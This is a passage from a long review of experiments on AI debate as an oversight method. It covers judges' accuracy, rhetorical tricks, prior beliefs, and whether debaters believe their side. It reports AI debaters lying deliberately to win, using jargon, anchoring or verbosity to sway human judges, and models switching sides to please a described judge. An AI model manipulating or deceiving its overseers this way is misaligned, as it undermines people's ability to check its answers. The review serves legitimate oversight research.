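| Correct side did not answer its opponent properly | 21% | – | 26% | – |
| Judge missed clear evidence or a clear argument | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |

In consultancy, the most common cause was the one in the story about Pashkov. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Debate largely removes this problem, at least when the opponent knows the story well.

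When a judge ends a debate early, the debaters can't reply to the last thing that impressed the judge. This should be easy to fix. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements or after changing their minds, and Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the number of rounds in advance.

Both teams traced a large share of wrong verdicts to weak play by the correct side, so they expected better debaters to produce better verdicts. But they looked for causes only in sessions that went wrong. Some correct verdicts may have depended on the wrong side missing a good argument that a more skilled debater would have found. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, and that such missed arguments are hard to identify, because someone would have to invent the better deception and guess whether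 the judge would have believed it.

The sessions also show why "honest debater" is a poor name for the debater defending the right answer. In two of the 24 debates with wrong verdicts, that debater said something false and got caught. In at least one case, a debater defending the right answer lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. Judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to, so lying could make the debater with the right answer lose.

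Judges reached the right verdict 84 per cent of the time, even though the experimenters had assigned the sides and the debaters were trying to win. On questions like these, a judge can often reach the truth without sincere debaters if software ensures that quotations are accurate and an opponent can quote the passages a debater leaves out.

### More persuasive debaters

To test whether better debaters help judges, Khan and colleagues measured how persuasive each debater was without using the correct answers. GPT-4-Turbo judged a tournament among 20 debaters, built from several language models with different ways of improving their arguments. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither debater gained from having the answer that was easier to defend.

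The results gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The debater from the main experiment was rated 141 on a scale that puts the basic version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at zero, so it should beat that model in about 69 per cent of their debates.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating, and the same was true of two other AI judges. In consultancy, the judge was right less often when the consultant had a higher rating, because becoming more persuasive helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer.

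This supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but mostly for AI judges. With human judges, the researchers compared the main debater with only two weaker ones, in 519 judgments on a separate set of 32 questions. As expected, people were less accurate with both weaker debaters. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results, even though their ratings (79 and −60) are further apart than those of the main debater (141) and the stronger of the two (79). AI judges and people may be persuaded by somewhat different things.

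It's also unclear whether persuasiveness itself made judges more accurate. The best predictor of a debater's rating was the language model behind it, and stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more quotations that the software could verify. Such quotations would help a judge even if the debaters' rhetoric had not improved. Choosing among more drafts from the same model did raise both ratings and accuracy, but the benefit levelled off at about 16 drafts for GPT-4-Turbo.

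Picking the best of 16 drafts is a much weaker form of optimisation than training. It can only find a trick that appears in one of the drafts, while training can find a rare trick and make it common. The models had also learned to be honest and helpful before the experiment, and Khan and colleagues say their results may not apply to deceptive models.

### What could explain the change

The experiments that found no benefit and those that found one differ in many ways at once.

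| | Single exchange, 2022 | With rebuttals, 2022 | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Length | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | 2.7 rounds on average | 3 rounds |
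| Debaters' incentive | Bonus for each judge persuaded | Bonus for each judge persuaded | Place on a leaderboard | Instructions, and selection of persuasive drafts |
| Comparison | Same passages without arguments | Same passages without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Difference in accuracy | 2 to 5 points lower | 2 to 3 points lower | 10 points higher | 10 points higher |

The number of rounds is an unlikely explanation. Rebuttals made no difference in the 2022 experiment, and the AI judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates when the debaters were trained for each format. Longer arguments don't seem to be the explanation either. When Khan and colleagues compared arguments of about 100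 words with ones of more than 300, human accuracy stayed within the usual range.

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters lied less because the judge could always ask for another round, in which the opponent might expose them. They also think the judge's questions helped. Yet fixed-length debates with no questions from the judge did just as well in 2024. Those debaters were language models, though, and people may respond differently to the threat of another round.

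The debaters' skill probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a 2023 study, human judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used the same version of the model in their first small experiment, without selecting among drafts, and accuracy was at least 86 per cent. The two studies differed in their instructions, judges and questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had found unambiguous, whereas debaters in the earlier study thought the official answer was disputable or wrong in about 13 per cent of cases.

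Judges' access to the story fits the pattern better, since debate helped only when judges couldn't look for the answer themselves. But nobody tested this by giving the same debates to one group of judges with the story and another without it.

The comparison condition also changed at the same time, and that alone could produce the pattern. In 2022, the judges who read no arguments still saw quotations picked by both sides. The later experiments compared debate with a consultant who quoted for one side only. Debate could beat consultancy simply because two opponents choose better quotations than one interested party. A direct test would hide the story from all judges and show one group the whole debate and another group only its quotations. None of these four studies did this with human judges.

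### A lack of information and a lack of skill

The judges in the later experiments could have answered most of the questions if they had had the story and enough time. People with unlimited time answer 89 per cent of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. The debaters only had to pass on the right facts, which the judges could understand immediately.

A judge who can see the text but lacks the skill to interpret it has a different problem. Suppose a town council can read the full inspection report on its bridge, including the line about 4 millimetres of rust, but doesn't know whether that much rust is dangerous. One engineer says it is and another says it isn't. Both can quote the report accurately, and the software will verify their quotations, but those quotations can't settle the disagreement. The council has to follow an argument about how steel fails.

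Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate. This may be because a disputed point in a story often comes down to a passage that one debater can find and the judge can read. Obfuscated arguments did appear in OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem but still could not solve it.

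Some of the mistakes in the hidden-text debates suggest that judges struggle when quotations cannot settle the question. In Khan and colleagues' study, 26 per cent of the wrong verdicts in debates involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14 per cent involved one that the story only implied. Michael and colleagues expect similar trouble with an expert's intuition, which may rest on thousands of cases, none of them decisive on its own. When Khan and colleagues tried debates between AI models without a hidden text, they saw little benefit. Judges also have no reason to favour either answer about an invented story beforehand, whereas people often come to a real dispute already leaning towards one side.

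## Human judges with prior beliefs and under rhetorical pressure

People who judge arguments about masks or vaccines usually start with an opinion, and a debater can exploit habits such as trusting whoever sounds like an expert. Researchers have tested debate on judges like these.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people for their views on COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical. They judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given them, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancy,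 one copy defended an answer picked at random. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. Debate's lead among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference in its lead between the two groups once the analysis allows for each person judging several claims (p = 0.13).

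Debate's advantage over consultancy with mainstream judges came mainly from leading fewer of them to abandon right answers. The judges corrected 43 per cent of their wrong initial answers after debate and 42 per cent after consultancy. But they abandoned only 13 per cent of their right initial answers after debate, compared with 36 per cent after consultancy, where nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for a wrong answer.

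This was a mild test of prior beliefs, because the two groups started only 2 points apart. Scepticism about COVID-19 evidently did not lead people to the wrong answer on most of these claims. The judges' confidence in their initial answers is more informative. Debate corrected 62 per cent of wrong initial answers when the judge's confidence was 40 or lower on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 33 per cent when it was above 70.

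The published version also has people judge claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was apparently smaller on climate claims.

### Judges who start below chance

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a team led by Maria Victoria Carro used beliefs that did point to the wrong answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The participant then chose between two more specific statements:

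- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. (True)
- The United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, but gave up after concluding that it was not viable. (False)

Next, the participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. One debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other, which had not yet seen this argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Both debaters had instructions to treat winning as their main objective.

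Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of the 92 judges in this condition chose the true statement, where guessing would have given about 50 per cent. The figure was this low because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief and aimed for a sample in which half the judges held that belief. Only 20 per cent of the judges who held it chose the true specific statement. Judges with a true general belief did better, but not by enough to raise the overall figure to 50 per cent, because knowing that supersonic aircraft exist doesn't tell anyone what US policy was.

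After the debate, 57.6 per cent were right (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

| Condition and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 38% | 34% |

The gain from debate is harder to interpret because the judges started below chance. If the debates had only confused people, so that they all guessed, accuracy would still have risen from 41 to about 50 per cent. But guessing would have made the judges with true beliefs less accurate, and they became more accurate. In total, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, so the debates did more than confuse them. The final accuracy is still not impressive, since 53 of 92 answers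 were right and guessing at random would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time.

The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than the change in accuracy suggests. That change was 19 points better with debate, but final accuracy was only 9 points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The rest of the 19-point difference comes from the judges' accuracy before they read anything. Judges in the consultancy condition had fewer mistakes to correct, because fewer of them held false beliefs and those who did were already right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the debate condition.

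Debate corrected 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong (35 per cent), and consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41 per cent). Among the judges who started out right, debate misled 4 of 38 (11 per cent) and consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44 per cent). The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern. This pattern is better evidence for debate than the difference in gains, because it depends less on how many judges started out wrong.

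Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, and from 58 to 68 in debate. Judges who had read a debate were more often right when they were confident. They were right in 61 per cent of all their verdicts, and in 74 per cent of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, about the same as when the question matched the debate. This might mean that the debates corrected people's wider beliefs, but with so few judges the result could also be due to chance.

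There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The questions were also simple, since a judge only had to learn a fact, such as the existence of Concorde, rather than follow a long chain of reasoning.

### Knowing what the AI system thinks

A judge with no opinion about the question may still have a strong one about the AI system. Someone whose job is to check a system's answers probably assumes that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, and showed them its answers.

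In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for as long as they liked. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

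The participants were right 71 per cent of the time. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always copied the model's answer, so their efforts to check it made them slightly less accurate.

Reading both arguments did not significantly change people's overall accuracy (73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without them). It did make them less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, so the result needs confirming. But it is the most important result for oversight, because a judge adds nothing by agreeing with the model when it is right.

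Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the right answer together by asking several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work with a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

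Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot did worse. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot's answers to the rest. This works well as long as people can answer questions that the chatbot can't, but it involves no real checking and will stop helping as models improve.

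The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions written by GPT-4. One item asked for a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list suggested looking up the two candidate words for "cry". Experts thought that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of its research questions was likely to lead people towards the truth.

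The lists did not help. People with the lists were right 73 per cent of the time, people without them 74 per cent, and GPT-4 75 per cent. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

This second experiment did not test debate, because nobody argued for the other answer. But together the two experiments suggest that, as a precaution, the judge should not know which side the model would have chosen. Randomly assigning sides hides this by default. In "open" debates, where a model first picks its own answer, a judge who knows which answer it picked may defer to the model.

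### Voting and discussion

If individual judges are unreliable, a group might do better. Carro's team tested this in two ways.

They first formed 72 groups of three, for the analysis only, from people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right for 43.1 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards, the best result in the study.

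Of this 19-point gain, 13 points came from improvement among the groups' individual members, and the rest came from voting. A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 65 per cent of the time, but if each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when the debate has already brought most judges to the right side, and reduces accuracy when it hasn't. The difference between weighted and simple voting is only two groups out of 72, too small to show that weighting helps.

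The team also had people discuss the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion, but the participants' confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, without being told they were models. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

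The participants had all read the same short debate, so they had little new information to share. Discussion might still help with harder questions, where different people notice different things.

The groups also judged only statements that the researchers had assigned, so the results don't show how well a jury would resist judge hacking.

### AI judges with beliefs

Both teams repeated their experiments with language models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human judges and asked it to judge as that person. With these descriptions, it judged 78.5 per cent of debates correctly when the debaters knew the description and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. Without a description, it judged 69.8 per cent correctly, about the same as people. The paper does not establish why a description should help. The debaters were also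 copies of GPT-4o, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model.

Carro's team got much less encouraging results. When they did not give the models any beliefs, accuracy before and after reading the debates was as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
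| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68% | 59% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the larger models had little to gain, because they had probably learned these facts in training. Human judges started much lower and could learn from the debate.

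The three small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27 per cent when that argument came second. For Llama the figures were 83 and 42 per cent. Much of their loss of accuracy therefore came from favouring whichever argument came first.

The team then instructed models to hold a false general belief, to imitate the human judges who were mistaken. Debate partly corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 4 to 20 per cent. But GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13 to 8 per cent, so debate seems to have entrenched their assigned belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief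 may just have been following instructions.

Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not help either. When three copies had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer or failed to agree. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent when they discussed the debate. However, the researchers had also given these judges different demographic descriptions, so either kind of variety might explain the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to any method.

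### Persuasion that keeps to the facts

In all of these experiments, the debaters chose how to argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a team led by Gefei Liu at Brown University instead changed how one debater argued and measured how much this affected the verdict.

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a high-school quarterback disappears before a big game. His mother has locked him in the TV room because she thinks football is too dangerous. She claims he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter that morning, but it is in his locker at school. One AI debater accused the mother, and the other argued that the quarterback had staged his own disappearance. The judges, who had not read the story, read six turns of debate (an account of the events, an argument and a rebuttal from each side) and then said who was guilty.

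For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate. They then rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- Anchoring, which arranges the argument so that information the judge met early on has too much influence.
- Fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two explanations.
- Jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding anything to it.
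- Verbosity, which makes an argument longer.

In half of the rewritten debates, the debater accusing the real culprit used the technique, and in the other half, the one accusing an innocent suspect did. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Switching a technique from one debater to the other would therefore change the result by about 17 points.

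The estimates for the individual techniques were 9.2 points for anchoring, 7.1 for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon and 11.1 for verbosity. None of these is statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be chance. The study therefore supports the view that such techniques work as a group, but we can't tell from it which ones work. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason instead of the length.

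The study's design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Before showing the rewritten debates to people, Liu's team tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the technique persuaded at least one model and put off none, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of arguments selected because they persuaded AI judges.

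The researchers also left the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain debate. If one debater offered a false choice, the other never pointed it out, because its rebuttal answered the original argument. This matters because the case for debate depends on the opponent exposing such tricks. The experiment measures the effect of unanswered rhetoric, but not how much of that effect would remain after a good reply.

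The statistical analysis treats every participant as independent, although they read only 68 different debates based on four stories. Allowing for this might widen the confidence interval.

The same limitation affects another finding in the study. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and only 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the lower accuracy may have arisen because the second two stories were harder.

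After giving their verdict, 88 people correctly identified the side that had used a technique, and 48 per cent of them had voted for that side, compared with 63 per cent of everyone else. Recognising a technique may protect people from it, or people who have just voted against a debater may be quicker to call it biased. Judges who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence, such as the lunch in the locker, were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested this.

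The prompts told both debaters to keep to the facts of the story. They could interpret the evidence differently, but they could not invent evidence or use anything from outside the story. Following this rule did not protect the verdict, because a debater could use any of the four techniques without breaking it. An argument can be padded, full of jargon or badly reasoned without misreporting the facts. Software that checks quotations would not have caught these techniques either. A rule against fallacies might, but someone would have to decide what counts as a fallacy, and the debaters often disagree about that.

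Even the debater accusing the real culprit was acting strategically, in Habermas's sense, when it used jargon to sound authoritative. The jargon pushed judges towards the truth in that case, but for a reason unrelated to who was guilty.

### Correcting judges and steering them

Debate can correct people's mistakes and still leave them open to manipulation. The experiments' results on these two effects don't conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Rahman's and Carro's teams compared judges' answers before and after a debate, while Liu's team compared two versions of the same debate.

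Suppose 100 town councils each have to decide whether an unsafe bridge should stay open. Before hearing any arguments, 41 of them would get it right. After a plain debate, 58 would. If the debater defending the bridge then adds some impressive engineering jargon, and this moves verdicts by 9 points, 49 councils get it right. They are still better off than they were without a debate, but the jargon has won the wrong side nine extra verdicts. (The numbers come from different experiments, so this only illustrates how both results can be true.)

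A council making a single decision cares most that 49 is more than 41, but the nine extra verdicts matter more to a developer using the verdicts to train a model. The debater would gain from jargon whichever side it defended, so it would learn to use it every time. Liu's team told their debaters which techniques to use, so their study doesn't show that a model would discover them in training.

If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might cancel out, and judges would again side with the better evidence. Or the jargon might obscure the evidence, and judges would rely on their prior beliefs. In Liu's study, no debate had both sides using a technique, so we can't tell from the results which would happen.

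## Tests of whether it matters that a debater believes its side

In most debate experiments, the debater with the false answer is treated as the liar, although it may believe what it says. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before having them debate.

Without such a measurement, earlier results are hard to interpret. A capable model often knows the answer to a factual question, so the debater on the correct side is usually also the one that believes its case. It may win because the truth is easier to defend, or because models argue better for what they believe. For example, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, and either explanation could account for that. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required debaters to stick to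 one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when a model is mistaken. Suppose a debater that believes its side beats one that doesn't in 60 per cent of debates, and the truth itself gives no advantage. If two copies of a model debate questions that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, the true answer wins 58 per cent of the debates. If the model gets only 30 per cent of the questions right, the true answer wins 46 per cent, which is worse than chance.

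### Finding out what a model believes

Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The researchers asked each question five times to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to take a clear position in no more than 50 words, and the researchers counted the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The paper's consistency scores imply that each model gave differing answers to only three to five of these questions when asked six times.

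A stable answer isn't necessarily a belief. One of the questions is whether a judge should take a bribe, and a model that has learned to refuse bribes will say no however the question is worded, even if it has nothing like a conviction. Carro and colleagues partly follow Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, but those standards also require accuracy, which nobody can check on questions without a right answer. Kabir and colleagues look instead at whether a model keeps defending its position under pressure. Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak and note that researchers haven't agreed on a better one.

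### Choosing a side to please the judge

Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. It first read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they read no description of the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference, in both debate and consultancy). By Kabir and colleagues' standard, this might mean that the beliefs were shallow. Carro and colleagues reply that the models had instructions to persuade the judge, so they had a reason to set their beliefs aside. In either case, a model's choice of side is poor evidence of what it believes, which is a problem for protocols that let debaters choose.

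The described judge did not exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, gave the verdicts, with instructions to be objective.

### More persuasive, but not better argued

Each pair of models debated all 145 questions, with each model defending both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The researchers calculated Elo ratings as Khan and colleagues had done, then recalculated them treating each model as two debaters, one arguing for the model's beliefs and the other against them.

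In simultaneous debates, where neither side sees the other's current turn, overall ratings ranged from 111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. In separate debates where the models took turns, Claude was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own beliefs, but fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. Models also did better when arguing for what they believed in consultancy, where there is no opponent, so the pattern doesn't depend on having one.

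The researchers then had a version of GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments on the same question, in which one model had argued both for and against its own belief. There were three pairs per question for each model, or 1,740 in total. GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). These arguments were also slightly more aggressive towards the opponent.

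So the models won more often with arguments that looked worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which can make people's stories longer and more elaborate. They doubt how far this applies to language models, which work very differently.

There are simpler explanations. The two judges were different models and answered different questions. Claude decided which position was right after reading a whole debate, while GPT-5 compared two isolated arguments and picked the one that was clearer or better supported. An argument for taking a bribe can be very clear without convincing anyone to take one. The debater with the less attractive side may also need more evidence and examples, because the judge won't accept its conclusion without them.

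### A side that everyone prefers

The same difference between the sides could explain why belief seemed to help. Suppose four models all believe that a judge shouldn't take a bribe, and the AI judging their debates agrees. If the AI judge sides against taking the bribe in 85 of 100 debates, whichever model defends that side, each model will win 85 per cent of its debates when it argues for its belief and 15 per cent when it argues against it. Belief would then appear to have a large effect even if the models argued equally well on both sides.

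Having every model defend both sides prevents one model from always getting the easier side, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the models agree, the side they all believe may still be the easier one to defend.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs probably had a substantial influence on its verdicts. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5 per cent of them favoured the same side. If each verdict had been a coin toss, the more common verdict would have made up about 58 per cent on average. The significance tests they report for the debates compare the models with each other, not the side a debater believed with the side it didn't.

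Questions on which the models disagree could separate the effect of believing a position from the effect of the position itself. If o3 thinks the scientist should leave the project and Gemini thinks she should stay, both can argue for leaving against the same opponent, and only o3 will believe what it argues.

Carro and colleagues say that their findings support the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The findings show at most that models are less persuasive when they defend what they don't believe. The experiment can't show whether a debater's belief in its side helps a judge find the truth, because the questions had no right answers, or whether people would respond the same way, because the judge was an AI model.

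### The second speaker's advantage

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker did better. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pair's 290 debates.

The debate format favours the second speaker. Over three rounds, the first speaker can reply to its opponent twice and the second three times, and nobody can answer the last reply. Carro and colleagues call the judge's preference for the second speaker a bias, but a perfectly fair judge might also find that speaker more convincing.

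Simultaneous debates give both sides the same number of replies, and researchers can show the judge each debate in both orders. The later study with human judges used simultaneous debates for this reason. The format removes the second speaker's extra reply but not a judge's preference for whichever argument comes first.

### When people know that an opponent is playing a role

Psychologists have compared real dissenters with devil's advocates, who argue against a group because someone has asked them to. Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an accident victim should get. The experimenters had written the other members' messages in advance. All the participants favoured less than $150,000, and in some groups another member argued for much more.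 Participants learned either that she believed this or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice disagreed from a script. In some groups she played a real dissenter. In others she played a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her own opinion, knew that she disagreed with her assigned side, or knew that she agreed with it. Only the real dissenter led people to think of more solutions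 and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe her side did no better than the other two devil's advocates, although she used exactly the same words as the real dissenter.

These experiments show that listeners react differently when they know that somebody has assigned the speaker a role. They do not show that sincere people argue better, because the script kept the arguments the same. One reason for the difference, Nemeth suggests, is that you can't persuade someone who is playing a part to change her position. We would also expect a difference under Habermas's theory, in which every assertion includes a claim to sincerity.

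The judge in an AI debate usually knows that the experimenters assigned the sides, so both debaters are in the position of a devil's advocate. But the judge hears an advocate for each side and does not belong to a group defending its opinion. Nemeth also measured how people thought rather than whether they were right, and she reports that dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. Experimenters could easily test whether the effect carries over to AI debate by showing two groups of judges the same debate and telling only one group that the debaters chose their own sides.

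Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied unscripted disagreement in groups of three, drawn from 201 employees and managers. Some groups had members who really disagreed about a decision, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. The dissenters' beliefs could affect what they said, so the study is closer to a test of sincerity than a scripted one would be. But it doesn't show whether the dissenters had better arguments or the others took them more seriously.

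### Debaters who come to believe their side

Assigning someone a side can also change what that person believes. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research. They answered questions just before the debate and again after about an hour of argument. For one question, they estimated how likely it was that a factual statement was true, and a correct answer improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

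Debaters on opposing sides held the same beliefs about the facts before they learned which side they would argue. After they learned their sides, but before the debate, they rated facts that favored their own side as 7.2 percentage points more likely than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that teams on their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

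Hearing the other side did not clearly correct this. The gap in beliefs about the facts was still 5.1 points after the debate, and the decrease could be due to chance. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. Experienced debaters distorted the facts about half as much as the others. One cause of the distortion was that debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other, and evidently did not allow for this when judging the facts.

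A debater assigned a side can therefore come to believe it a little more. This doesn't help a judge, because it happens equally on the right and wrong sides. It also seems to have made the debaters less accurate. At the online competitions, adjudicators who answered the same questions had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, while the debaters had about 65 per cent.

The study also contains the closest thing to a test of sincerity in human debaters. Because sides were assigned at random, Schwardmann and colleagues could compare the scores the same person received when their earlier beliefs fitted the assigned side and when they didn't. Debaters scored very slightly higher when their beliefs fitted, but the difference (p < 0.1) falls short of the usual standard of significance. The study measured beliefs about a few relevant facts, not whether the debater agreed with the motion, and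 the adjudicators scored performance on questions without a right answer.

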